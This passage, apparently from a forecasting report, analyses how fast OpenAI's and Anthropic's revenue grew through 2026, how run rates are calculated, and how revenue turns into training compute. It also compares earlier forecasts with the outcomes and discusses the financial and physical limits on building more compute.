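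The railway record also suggests that forecasters should discount announced plans. If companies completed 54% of the $10 trillion in data center projects that Roach cites, the same share as in the railway boom, they would spend about $770 billion a year through 2032, almost exactly Goldman Sachs' figure for 2026. Annual investment would stay flat for seven years instead of doubling, and most further growth in compute would have to come from better chips. One railway boom is a poor basis for a precise discount, but it shows how a forecast based on announced projects could be far too high even if companies never stopped building.

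The timing is the hardest part to predict. Cahn first raised his question in 2023, and spending has risen in the three years since. The railway skeptics had the same problem. They began to warn of disaster in 1844 and lost credibility when none came, just before the largest wave of new projects.

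## Whether revenue can keep multiplying

The four views imply different answers about how long the labs' revenue can keep growing several-fold a year. Nearly three years of figures and several forecasts that have come due are now available to test them.

### The record through November 2026

At the start of 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined run rate of $2.1 billion. By You and Bye's count, it reached $6.5 billion a year later, $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion in August. Anthropic then grew to $81 billion by October 31, while OpenAI has stayed at about $50 billion since late September, for a total of about $131 billion. *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026), citing anonymous sources in the Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI ended November about 20% below its internal expectations, which implies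 that it had expected roughly $62 billion.

| Period | Combined run rate | Annualized growth factor |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $2.1 billion to $6.5 billion | 3.1× |
| 2025 | $6.5 billion to $30 billion | 4.7× |
| January–March 2026 | $30 billion to $55 billion | 11× |
| April–July 2026 | $55 billion to $105 billion | 7× |
| August–October 2026 | $105 billion to $131 billion | 2.4× |

You and Bye warn against taking growth rates over such short periods literally, because the dates and amounts are uncertain. If the $105 billion figure is for mid-August rather than the end of July, the last growth rate becomes 2.9×. If OpenAI was already at $44 billion by then, it falls to about 2.1×. All of these rates are far below the pace of early 2026.

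Growth has also slowed in dollars. The labs added almost $11 billion a month to their run rate from January through July, and about $9 billion a month from August through October. Exponential growth requires the monthly increase to keep rising.

Revenue growth for the year still looks exceptional. Combined revenue had grown 4.4× by the end of October, which exceeds the 4× threshold in the AI Futures Project's test for shorter timelines, but most of that growth came in the first seven months.

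Each lab's revenue has grown less steadily than the combined total. In August and September, Anthropic added about $6 billion to its run rate and OpenAI added nearly $10 billion. In October, Anthropic added $10 billion and OpenAI added almost nothing. The combined total grew 7–8% a month throughout. Some customers probably moved from one lab to the other and back, so fast or stalled growth at a single lab is weak evidence about overall demand for AI.

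Customers can also move to other companies. Forlini reports that Google's newest model has been taking market share since its release in late November, and the two-lab total does not include sales that go to Google. The total still covers most of the specialist developers' revenue. You and Bye found that every other company devoted mainly to developing models had revenue below $1 billion a year at last report.

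### What a run rate measures

Anthropic calculates its run rate as follows:

run rate = 13 × usage fees over the latest 28 days + 12 × monthly subscription fees

Anthropic appears to have used this method since well before its share offering. Willison (2026) quotes the same formula from a Reuters Breakingviews column published in May, so the company's figures from before and after the filing should be comparable.

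The multiplication magnifies anything unusual in the 28 days. If a customer spends $100 million on a one-time project in that window, the run rate rises by $1.3 billion. If usage halves during one holiday week, the usage part of the run rate falls by an eighth. As Ehsan notes, Anthropic cautions in its prospectus that the figure is not a forecast, that nobody outside the company has verified it, and that it can include amounts from customers whom Anthropic later finds to have broken its usage policies. Anthropic also warns there that run-rate growth will slow, possibly sharply.

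Booked revenue is more reliable than run rate but slower to show a change. Anthropic booked $16.956 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 47% from $11.555 billion in the second. Because this compares whole quarters, it includes growth that had already happened by July. Between the end of July and the end of September, Anthropic's run rate rose only from about $65 billion to about $71 billion, a pace of 1.7× a year. Annualizing the 47% quarterly growth gives more than 4.5×.

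The price cuts and discounts that Nolan describes account for little of the slowdown. Adding back the $600 million they cost would raise third-quarter growth from 47% to 52%, still far below the second quarter's 144%.

### Checking press reports against booked revenue

Most run rates become public through leaks, which are sometimes badly wrong. In September 2026, press reports put Anthropic's run rate above $100 billion. The prospectus gives no figure for that month, but Ehsan calculates from it that the run rate was about $71 billion on September 30.

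Booked revenue provides an independent check on the run rate. A run rate of $100 billion at the end of September would mean that Anthropic earned about $7.7 billion in the last 28 days of the quarter. That would leave $9.3 billion of the quarter's booked revenue for the first 64 days, or about $53 billion a year. But the company's run rate had already passed $65 billion by the end of July, according to Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026), so revenue would have had to fall in August and then nearly double. With a run rate of $71 billion at the end of September, revenue in the first 64 days would average about $66 billion a year, which is consistent with the Axios figure.

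OpenAI's figures have the same problem. On September 29, Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, put its annual recurring revenue at nearly $70 billion, but the later Wall Street Journal report implies about $50 billion for the same date. OpenAI's third-quarter revenue was $10 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. If OpenAI was earning nearly $70 billion a year in September, it must have been earning only about $26 billion a year in July and August, when other reports had it above $40 billion. The $50 billion figure implies about $35 billion a year for those months, which is closer to those reports.

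The difference may come from the definition. Landymore (2026) explains in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* that OpenAI adds its income from active subscriptions to a projection of how much customers will use its products over a year. A projection leaves more room for judgment than multiplying the last 28 days of revenue by 13. OpenAI declined to tell Forlini how it does the calculation.

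Leaks of booked revenue have been much more accurate. Axios reported that Anthropic's second-quarter revenue was more than $11.5 billion, and the filing put it at $11.555 billion. In October, *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports* (Dina, 2026) gave a third-quarter figure within 1% of the final number. Forecasters who have to rely on the press should prefer quarterly revenue, even though it arrives later.

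### Sales through cloud platforms

Anthropic and OpenAI also book cloud sales differently. Suppose a customer buys $100 of usage through a cloud platform that keeps $20. Anthropic books the full $100 as revenue and the $20 as an expense, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), which cites the prospectus. OpenAI would book only the $80 it receives.

The difference in accounting affects comparisons between the labs more than it affects growth. If half of Anthropic's sales went through platforms that kept a fifth of the revenue, OpenAI's method would lower Anthropic's October run rate from $81 billion to about $73 billion. Anthropic would still be well ahead. The labs' combined revenue would have grown about 19-fold since the start of 2025 instead of 20-fold. Growth would be slightly lower because Anthropic's share of the total has risen from 15% to 62%, so the adjustment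 reduces recent revenue more. The distortion would be larger if the platforms kept much more, but it can't account for growth on this scale.

### Base rates for growth

You and Bye describe both labs as growing about as fast as any company of their size ever has, or faster. Technology companies with more than $1 billion in revenue very rarely grow more than 100% a year. In 2025, Epoch AI measured OpenAI's growth at 3.2× a year since the end of 2023 and called it among the fastest in corporate history. These comparisons show that such growth is rare, but they are less useful for predicting when it will end, because almost no company has been in the same position.

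Smaller companies provide more data. Figures from the investor ICONIQ on fast-growing software companies with more than $50 million in revenue suggest that the growth rate falls by a third to a half each time revenue doubles. The low end of this range is close to the 30% that Erdil chose by judgment.

The labs have not followed the ICONIQ pattern so far. OpenAI's revenue rose from $2 billion at the end of 2023 to $13 billion in August 2025, which is 2.7 doublings and growth of about 220% a year. If growth had started at that rate, the pattern would have reduced it to between 34% and 74% a year by August 2025. Instead, OpenAI's revenue tripled over the next twelve months. The gap between actual and predicted growth is larger for the two labs together. Their combined revenue doubled more than five times between the start of 2024 and August 2026, which under the pattern should have reduced growth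 from 210% a year to about 21% at most.

The pattern could still apply in the future. The table shows what it would imply from now on, starting from $131 billion and growth of 200% a year (3×), which is between the pace of the past year and the pace since August. For simplicity, growth stays constant within each doubling.

| Combined revenue | Growth, falling by a third per doubling | Date reached | Growth, falling by half per doubling | Date reached |
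|---|---|---|---|---|
| $131 billion | 200% | October 2026 | 200% | October 2026 |
| $262 billion | 133% | Mid-2027 | 100% | Mid-2027 |
| $524 billion | 89% | Spring 2028 | 50% | Mid-2028 |
| $1.05 trillion | 59% | Spring 2029 | 25% | Early 2030 |
| $2.1 trillion | 40% | Late 2030 | 12.5% | Spring 2033 |

Even if the labs start growing like ordinary successful software companies, their revenue reaches $1 trillion a year by about 2030. Base rates are much stronger evidence against forecasts of $10 trillion or $100 trillion.

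Anthropic's own history is too short to narrow the range. Cape Fear Advisors, an investment newsletter, measured the company's growth in eight ways and used each to project revenue over the following year. The slowest growth rate gave $193 billion. If the third quarter's slowdown continued, with each quarter's growth rate about a third of the one before, revenue would be only $82 billion. The other large technology companies the newsletter examined had settled into a steadier pattern by the same stage.

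October's figures make the low projection look too pessimistic. Under that projection, Anthropic's fourth-quarter revenue would be about $19.5 billion, or $78 billion annualized, but its run rate had already passed that level a month into the quarter. Some professional forecasts were even lower. An HSBC analyst projected revenue of $241 billion for Anthropic in 2030, which would require growth of only about a third a year from here.

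### New capabilities and new adoption curves

Critics of revenue extrapolation object that a trend line doesn't show what causes the growth. The revenue of any company growing faster than the economy will exceed the whole economy if extrapolated far enough, so this absurd result isn't itself evidence that AI will transform the economy. Those who take the trend seriously need a reason for growth to continue, and the best available is that each large gain in capability opens a new market.

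This is You and Bye's idea of stacked S-curves, in which growth surges after each such gain and slows until the next. OpenAI's early history fits this pattern. Epoch AI found that OpenAI's revenue grew at 13.8× a year from March to December 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and that growth slowed sharply to 3.2× a year at the end of 2023.

Coding agents are the clearest recent example. Anthropic released its agent, Claude Code, in mid-2025. Its revenue reached $1 billion a year within six months and more than $2.5 billion by February 2026, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. That was about 18% of Anthropic's run rate of $14 billion. Direct sales of Claude Code therefore explain only part of the growth, although other companies also pay to use Anthropic's models in their own coding tools.

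Anthropic's run rate in 2026 has roughly the shape this account predicts.

| Period in 2026 | Anthropic's run rate | Average growth per month |
|---|---|---|
| January to April | $9 billion to $30 billion | 49% |
| April to end of July | $30 billion to $65 billion | 20–25% |
| August and September | $65 billion to $71 billion | 4.5% |
| October | $71 billion to $81 billion | 14% |

Revenue growth surged after the coding agents improved, then slowed for half a year. October probably did not begin another surge. A new market should have raised the two labs' combined revenue, but in October that total grew only slightly faster than in August and September, and OpenAI's revenue was flat.

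In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) attributes the summer slowdown to competition. Users disliked several of Anthropic's models, data retention rules held back another, and OpenAI's Astra model was impressive. He expected growth to pick up in the fourth quarter, and October's revenue fits that forecast. The Wall Street Journal's sources similarly blamed OpenAI's later stall on the poor reception of GPT-6.2, but this can explain only part of the stall, because revenue was already flat in October and the model came out in November.

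According to the prospectus, more than 80% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue came from models it had released in the previous six months. Azhar (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 in seven charts*, concludes that new models seem to be the key to igniting growth. But much of that 80% is existing demand, because most customers switch to a better model when one appears and would have kept paying for the old one otherwise. The figure is better evidence that a lab would lose customers to rivals if it stopped releasing models than that every release creates a new market.

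The size of the successive markets is another difficulty. To triple revenue in a year, the labs have to add twice what they already earn. Starting from $131 billion, that means adding $262 billion in the first year, $786 billion in the second and almost $2.4 trillion in the third. Each new market has to be three times as large as the last, or new markets have to arrive more often.

The labs' revenue could in principle keep multiplying. Anthropic estimates in its prospectus that knowledge workers earned more than $40 trillion worldwide in 2025, and the labs' combined revenue is about 0.3% of that. But nobody has yet shown that the likely next steps, agents for large projects or for general office work, would be worth several times as much as coding agents, or that they will arrive within a year.

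A slowdown between thresholds looks the same as a final slowdown until the next large gain in capability. If the labs' combined revenue growth then returns to 4× a year or more, as it did after coding agents improved, that would strongly support the stacked-curve account. If a much better model mainly moves customers from one lab to another, the market for this kind of AI is probably maturing.

### How earlier forecasts did

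Early in 2026 Epoch AI fitted exponential trends to each lab's revenue and found growth of 3.4× a year for OpenAI and 10× for Anthropic. These trends implied that Anthropic would pass OpenAI in August 2026 at about $43 billion, with a 90% interval from February 2026 to April 2027. It did so around the start of April, about four months earlier than projected, with revenue of about $30 billion to OpenAI's $25 billion.

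The underlying growth rates were less accurate, too low for Anthropic and too high for OpenAI. If Anthropic had grown at 10× a year from its level at the start of the year, it would have reached about $34 billion by the end of July, barely half the actual figure. The gap has since narrowed, and by the end of October the projection was $61 billion and the actual figure $81 billion. At 3.4× a year, OpenAI would have reached about $64 billion by the end of November, well above the $50 billion it reported.

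Epoch AI also tested whether Anthropic's growth had begun to slow. A model in which growth slowed to 7× a year after July 2025 fitted the data moderately better, with a likelihood ratio of 7 to 1. That model predicted the crossing for December 2026, eight months later than it actually happened. Anthropic's fastest growth as a large company came almost immediately after the apparent slowdown.

The labs had better information but did not consistently forecast better. According to investor reports, OpenAI budgeted for growth of about 2.2× in 2026, and its run rate had grown 2.4× by the end of November. Anthropic projected 4× or less but grew 9× in ten months. In the spring it told investors that its run rate would exceed $50 billion by the end of July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*, and it reached $65 billion. A company raising money has a reason to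 set targets it can beat, which may explain some of this caution. Internal targets are not always too low, however, since OpenAI fell short of one in November.

*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), part of the *AI 2027* scenario, projected that the leading AI company's revenue would grow a little over 3× a year, from $14 billion in 2025 to $45 billion in 2026 and $140 billion in 2027. Dean started from OpenAI's revenue of $1 billion in 2023 and about $4 billion in 2024, and expected growth to slow gradually. The forecast has held up well, although two data points are little evidence for a three-year projection.

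Dean's forecast for 2026 was too low for Anthropic, which took the lead. Anthropic booked $33.2 billion in revenue in the first nine months, and it will end the year with about $53 billion if its run rate stays at October's level. Dean also expected the leading company to reach a run rate of $50 billion by the end of 2026, which Anthropic passed by July at the latest. The $50 billion figure was almost exactly right for OpenAI, the company he used as his model.

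Dean's two figures for 2026 are not quite consistent, so the size of his forecast's error depends on which measure is used. When revenue triples steadily over a year, the year's total is about 61% of the run rate at the end, so a total of $45 billion would imply a closing run rate of about $74 billion. His forecast was about 15% too low measured by annual revenue and at least 38% too low measured by run rate.

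Dean also cites a projection by FutureSearch, a forecasting company, that the leading AI company would reach $100 billion in revenue in mid-2027. FutureSearch looked at how long the fastest-growing companies had taken to go from $1 billion to $100 billion, and found that the time had been shrinking. Doing it in four years would be a record, but in line with the trend. FutureSearch also estimated what customers might pay for different kinds of AI agents.

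This forecast probably puts the date too late. Anthropic had a run rate of $1 billion at the start of 2025 and needs to grow only 1.4× a year from October to reach $100 billion by the end of June 2027. The rise from $1 billion would then have taken two and a half years or less. OpenAI would have to double its revenue in the seven months after November, a pace of 3.3× a year, and its revenue has not been growing lately.

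| Forecast | Prediction | Outcome so far | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, crossing point | August 2026 | About April 2026 | Too late |
| Epoch AI, Anthropic's trend | $61 billion in October 2026 | $81 billion | Too low |
| Epoch AI, OpenAI's trend | $64 billion in November 2026 | $50 billion | Too high |
| OpenAI's budget | 2.2× in 2026 | 2.4× by November | Slightly too low |
| Anthropic's projection | 4× or less in 2026 | 9× by October | Much too low |
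| Dean, leading company | $50 billion by end of 2026 | $81 billion in October | Too low |
| FutureSearch, leading company | $100 billion in mid-2027 | $81 billion in October 2026 | Probably too late |

Most of the errors were underestimates, but they are not seven independent results, because almost all of them came from missing Anthropic's surge in the first half of 2026. Anthropic's projection of its own growth had the largest error, while OpenAI's budget, which assumed the least growth, was among the most accurate. Extrapolation got the general scale of revenue right but assigned too much of it to OpenAI and too little to Anthropic.

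If the labs keep growing at their current rate of 2.4× a year, their revenue will reach about $255 billion in August 2027. That is less than the $315 billion required for another tripling or the roughly $290 billion that Erdil's rule implies. Three months of slower growth is too little evidence to settle on 2.4×, given what followed Anthropic's apparent slowdown in 2025, but it is enough to stop treating 3× as the cautious assumption.

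## How much revenue becomes training compute

How much training a given revenue pays for depends on four other quantities:

operations in final training runs = revenue × (compute spending ÷ revenue) × research share × final-run share × operations per dollar

The final-run share is the part of research spending that goes to the runs that produce released models. The rest pays for experiments, synthetic data and models that the labs never release.

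Training compute would grow as fast as revenue if the last four factors stayed constant, but all of them can change. Compute spending per dollar of revenue tends to fall as sales grow and a lab relies less on investors and lenders. The research share falls when customers want more capacity than the lab has to spare. That share is also getting harder to define, because researchers now use finished models in their work. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that coding-agent use by OpenAI's researchers, valued at customer prices, has recently doubled about every month.

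Operations per dollar depend on the chip's peak speed, its rental price, and utilization, the fraction of peak speed that a job achieves:

operations per dollar = peak operations per second × utilization × 3,600 ÷ price per chip-hour

An H100-class chip can perform at most about 10^15 operations per second at the precision commonly used for training. At 25% utilization and $2 an hour, a dollar buys about 4.5 × 10^17 operations. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and learns from the results, has much lower utilization than ordinary training, so a lab that shifts its budget toward it gets fewer operations for the same money.

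### Anthropic in 2025 and 2026

Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research compute in 2025, equal to 91% of its $4.5 billion revenue. Its gross margin of 40% implies that it spent another $2.7 billion on inference. Its total compute spending was therefore $6.8 billion, about 1.5 times revenue, and research accounted for 60% of it.

These figures are projections from late in the year. The prospectus shows a 2025 operating loss of more than $8 billion, well above the projected $5.2 billion (Almazora, 2026, *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill*). The projection left out depreciation and perhaps stock-based pay. The projected compute total of $6.8 billion looks more accurate. Anthropic's filings show $4.4 billion of compute and infrastructure expense in the first nine months of 2025, so reaching that total would require $2.4 billion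 in the fourth quarter, a plausible increase from $2.0 billion in the third.

The next table follows the ratio through 2026, with dollar amounts in billions. It uses prospectus figures from Sacra's company profile *Anthropic* and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). The compute figure for late 2025 assumes the $6.8 billion total, and the split between the first two quarters of 2026 is calculated from Sacra's second-quarter ratio.

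| Period | Revenue | Compute spending | Compute spending per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 2.01 |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 1.48 |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 1.19 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 4.7 | 3.4 | 0.72 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 11.6 | 5.6 | 0.48 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 17.0 | 9.9 | 0.58 |

Between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, Anthropic's revenue grew about twelvefold and its compute spending less than fivefold. A forecaster in late 2025 who knew the company's future revenue exactly, but assumed a constant ratio of compute spending to revenue, would have predicted $25 billion in compute spending for the third quarter of 2026, two and a half times the actual figure.

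The ratio rose again that quarter because $5 billion of the compute came from expensive short-term contracts. If short-term compute cost 50% more per hour, the $9.9 billion spent on compute that quarter bought only as much as $8.2 billion would have at long-term prices.

Anthropic's published accounts don't divide compute between research and inference. A forecaster can bound the split by assuming a gross margin and treating the whole cost of serving customers as inference compute. The table does this for the third quarter of 2026.

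| Assumed gross margin | Inference compute | Research compute | Research share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $8.5 billion | $1.4 billion | 14% |
| 60% | $6.8 billion | $3.1 billion | 31% |
| 70% | $5.1 billion | $4.8 billion | 48% |
| 80% | $3.4 billion | $6.5 billion | 66% |

Under this method, the margin can no longer be 40%, as it was in 2025, because inference alone would have cost more than all of Anthropic's compute. The method understates research somewhat, since the cost of serving customers also includes payments to cloud platforms. Anthropic's revenue is public to the nearest million dollars, but its annualized research compute could be anywhere from $5.5 billion to $26 billion, or 1.4 to 6.3 times the 2025 figure.

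### OpenAI's compute budgets

OpenAI spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025, according to press figures in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). It spent about $5 billion of the 2024 total on research, or close to three quarters, and about $8 billion of the 2025 total, or about half. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026.

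OpenAI's revenue was about $4 billion in 2024. Its run rate rose from about $5.5 billion to $21 billion during 2025, which implies revenue of roughly $12 billion for the year. Its 2026 run rates and third-quarter revenue of $10 billion imply roughly $36 billion for that year. The table compares OpenAI with Anthropic and with MiniMax and Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese developers that published detailed accounts when they listed their shares in January 2026.

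| Developer and period | Revenue | Compute spending | Compute spending per dollar of revenue | Research share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $27 million | $192 million | 7.1 | 95% |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $53 million | $180 million | 3.4 | 79% |
| OpenAI, 2024 | $4 billion | $6.8 billion | 1.7 | 74% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.5 billion | $6.8 billion | 1.5 | 60% |
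| OpenAI, 2025 | $12 billion | $16.3 billion | 1.4 | 50% |
| OpenAI, 2026 budget | $36 billion | $50 billion | 1.4 | Not disclosed |
| Anthropic, first nine months of 2026 | $33.2 billion | $18.8 billion | 0.57 | Not disclosed |

Developers with more revenue tend to spend less on compute per dollar earned and to use a smaller share of that compute for research, so their spending on research compute grows more slowly than revenue. At OpenAI in 2025, revenue roughly tripled, compute spending rose 2.4×, and research compute spending rose 1.6×. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's research capacity also roughly tripled between the end of 2024 and the end of 2025, to around 900,000 H100-equivalents. Capacity grew faster than spending because new capacity arrived late in the year and newer chips deliver more compute per dollar.

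Ranking the labs by revenue could be misleading, because the one with more revenue in 2026 may spend less on research compute. If OpenAI again gives half its compute to research, it will spend $25 billion on research compute this year. Anthropic will probably have much higher revenue, but if its compute spending stays at the third-quarter level through the end of the year, it would have to devote almost nine tenths of its compute to research to match OpenAI. OpenAI's figure is based on a budget announced in the spring. Its revenue has since fallen short of its plans, so it could spend less, but a moderate cut would not close the gap.

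### Final runs and experiments

Most research compute doesn't go into training the models that labs release. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated the share that does for three developers. They took research spending from the listing documents of MiniMax and Z.ai and from an earlier Epoch AI estimate for OpenAI. They estimated the number of operations used to train each released model and converted it to dollars with the utilization and price formula. To allow for the delay between training and release, they matched each year of spending to models released in the 12 months starting one quarter later.

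| Developer | Research compute spending | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

The MiniMax figure depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%. That figure is slightly too low, because Denain and Wu could not also remove the research spending behind those models.

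They had expected higher shares at companies trailing the frontier, which can copy what works and skip many experiments. MiniMax fits this expectation, but Z.ai does not. Three developers are too few to settle the question, but the share was below a quarter for all three, even though OpenAI spent more than twenty times as much as either of the others.

Final runs account for a larger share of operations than of spending, because experiments lose more chip time to failed jobs, debugging and waiting. If OpenAI's other research ran at half the utilization of its final runs, the final runs would account for about 17% of operations instead of 9.6%.

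All five factors can now be multiplied for Anthropic in 2025, borrowing a final-run share of 10% from OpenAI:

$4.5 billion × 1.5 × 60% × 10% × 4.5 × 10^17 operations per dollar ≈ 1.8 × 10^26 operations

This total covers all of the year's final runs, so the largest run would have been smaller. The estimate is also very uncertain. Denain and Wu allow for utilization of 15% to 35% in ordinary training and prices of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. With revenue and research spending held fixed, combining the extremes of those ranges with final-run shares between OpenAI's and MiniMax's gives totals from 7 × 10^25 to 7.7 × 10^26 operations, an elevenfold range.

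Revenue is a better guide to total research compute than to the size of the largest run. A lab that spends 10% of its research budget on final runs can double that to 20% by cutting everything else by only 11%, while doubling the whole research budget requires new money or a large cut in service to customers. The largest run can therefore double in a year when revenue and research spending are flat. It can also stay the same size while revenue triples, if the lab prefers to run more experiments or train several models.

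The relevant measure of compute depends on the forecast. Legal thresholds based on training compute apply to a single model, so revenue is of little use for predicting when a lab will cross one. A model of AI research such as the AI Futures Project's also uses the compute available for experiments as an input, and revenue is more useful for predicting that.

### Which way causation runs

Forecasting compute from revenue assumes that revenue leads to compute. The two have grown together at OpenAI, the only frontier lab that has disclosed its data center power over several years. The power figures and H100-equivalents below come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and the revenue figures are run rates at about the same dates.

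| End of year | Power | H100-equivalents | Revenue run rate | Revenue per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | 103,000 | $2 billion | $10 billion |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | 386,000 | $5.5 billion | $9 billion |
| 2025 | 1.9 GW | 1,743,000 | $21 billion | $11 billion |

Revenue per gigawatt barely changed while revenue and power each grew about tenfold. This apparent law rests on only three dates and on rounded power figures. If power in 2023 was actually 0.15 or 0.25 GW, that year's revenue per gigawatt would be $13 billion or $8 billion, respectively.

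One explanation is that compute limits sales, so revenue rises when new data centers open. In April 2026 Axios reported that even record capital spending was not buying enough compute to meet demand. The newsletter writer taekim reported in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* that OpenAI was using the shortage as a selling point, and thought Anthropic would probably suffer for having underestimated demand. Anthropic bought expensive short-term compute in the third quarter, which suggests that it was short of capacity.

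But compute can't be the only limit on revenue. At the end of 2025 OpenAI had almost 50% more H100-equivalents than Anthropic on Epoch AI's median estimates, but Anthropic passed it in revenue a few months later. OpenAI's revenue has also been flat since late September 2026, even though it planned to triple its compute spending that year. Scarce compute seems to hold back the lab whose models customers most want, while a lab with less popular models can have spare chips.

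It would be surprising if tripling compute always tripled revenue. Revenue depends on how much the extra compute improves a model, what the improvement is worth to customers, and what competitors charge. There is no obvious reason for these effects to combine into the same multiple every year, especially while the labs were changing how they train models.

It is more plausible that money determines compute than the reverse. Epoch AI argues that rapid growth in revenue and funding lets OpenAI and Anthropic secure a larger share of the world's chips. A company that plans its compute as a rough multiple of its expected income will produce a table like OpenAI's even if no law connects chips to sales.

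Labs sign multi-year contracts for compute based on expected revenue, but most of Anthropic's customers pay by usage and can leave. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that it may take on obligations "based on revenue expectations that may not be realized" (quoted in Rubio-Licht, 2026, *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem*). On September 30, its customers were under contract for $13.8 billion of future revenue, according to Sacra, about a fifth of what Anthropic must pay under its commitments in the following twelve months. The compute arriving in a given year thus reflects the revenue that the lab and its investors expected a year or two earlier.

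Capability could also drive both revenue and compute. A much better model attracts customers and makes investors more willing to pay for chips. Anthropic's quarterly figures allow a partial test of this, because its coding agents improved sharply at the end of 2025.

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue growth over previous quarter | Compute spending growth over previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2.3× | 1.4× |
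| Second | 2.4× | 1.6× |
| Third | 1.5× | 1.8× |

Revenue jumped first, and spending on compute caught up only after revenue growth had slowed. This order fits the explanation that capability raised revenue, which then paid for compute, and not the explanation that new compute let Anthropic meet demand it previously couldn't serve. Anthropic might still have served the new customers by moving chips away from research, which would not show up in total spending. The models that set off the surge were also developed with earlier research compute, which investors largely paid for.

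All three mechanisms probably operate, but over different periods. Within a quarter or two, installed chips limit how much a lab can sell. Over a year or two, revenue affects how many chips it can order. If capability stalled, growth in both revenue and compute could slow, and the past correlation between them would not have predicted the slowdown.

### Revenue per H100-equivalent

If compute limited sales and each chip always earned the same amount, a revenue forecast would also be a compute forecast. Erdil's figure of about $10,000 per chip per year, no higher than when ChatGPT came out, suggests that the amount each chip earns is constant.

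OpenAI's figure at the end of 2025 comes close. It had revenue of about $20 billion a year and 1.7 million H100-equivalents, or roughly $12,000 in annual revenue per H100-equivalent. Given the uncertainty in Epoch AI's chip estimate, the range is about $10,000 to $17,000. But the figure had been falling, from $19,400 at the end of 2023 to $14,200 at the end of 2024. Revenue grew about as fast as OpenAI's electric power but more slowly than its computing power, because newer chips perform more operations per watt.

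Anthropic's revenue per H100-equivalent moved the other way, rising from about $4,800 at the end of 2024 to $7,600 at the end of 2025. Together the two labs earned $10,900 per H100-equivalent at the end of 2024 and $10,200 a year later. Erdil's constant therefore fit the two labs well when combined, but did not fit either one individually.

There is a simple reason for a figure near $10,000:

revenue per H100-equivalent = yearly price of an H100-equivalent ÷ (compute spending ÷ revenue)

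In August 2025, three-year rental contracts cost $1.30 to $1.60 per H100-equivalent hour, or about $11,000 to $14,000 a year. A lab that spends as much on compute as it earns will take in about that much per chip each year, whatever its models can do. The constant may therefore have reflected rental prices and investors' willingness to cover other costs more than the value of AI work.

Anthropic has since departed from this pattern. In the third quarter of 2026 it spent 58 cents on compute per dollar of revenue, which implies revenue of $20,000 to $24,000 per H100-equivalent at 2025 rental prices. If it paid 30% more, in line with the 2026 rise in chip rental prices, the range rises to $25,000 to $31,000. These figures may be too high, because Anthropic rents many of Amazon's and Google's own chips, which can cost less than Nvidia's.

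Outside forecasts give each lab 5–6 GW by the end of 2026. For Anthropic, that would be about 6 million H100-equivalents if the new capacity is as efficient as Nvidia's GB200 systems. A cautious check is to divide Anthropic's October run rate by this larger, later fleet, which still gives about $13,000 per H100-equivalent, well above the $7,600 of a year earlier. For OpenAI, whose ratio is still about 1.4, the rental-price method gives $8,000 to $13,000, so Erdil's figure still describes it fairly well.

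Better use of the chips may explain part of the rise at Anthropic. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6× while its peak computing power grew 2.6×, so each H100-equivalent could serve nearly 1.8 times as much agent work as a year before. Revenue per H100-equivalent rises if the price of that work falls by a smaller factor.

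A lab can also raise its revenue per H100-equivalent by moving chips from research to inference. OpenAI earned about $12,000 per H100-equivalent in 2025, but it used only about half of its compute for inference, so it earned around $24,000 for each H100-equivalent that served customers. If it had moved a fifth of its research chips to inference and found buyers at the same prices, its revenue per H100-equivalent would have risen to more than $14,000, but it would have had less compute for research.

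The compute needed to earn a forecast level of revenue depends heavily on the assumed revenue per H100-equivalent. At $10,000 a year each, earning $1.2 trillion a year from AI would take 120 million H100-equivalents, six times all the AI computing power sold by the end of 2025. At $25,000, it would take 48 million.

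## Whether finance or physical supply limits compute growth

Earning $1.2 trillion a year from AI would take far more compute than the labs have now. They could fall short because nobody will pay for that compute in advance, or because the industry can't produce the chips, buildings and electricity in time. In late 2026, physical supply is the tighter limit for Anthropic, which holds about twice the cash it needs for the coming year's commitments. OpenAI's case is less clear because it has scaled back its plans once after investors grew uneasy.

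### Borrowing against future revenue

Anthropic announced in November 2025, when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion, that it would invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure. In an August 2026 case study, Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind this plan. Other companies borrowed the money, and lenders relied on Anthropic's promise to pay rent for years.

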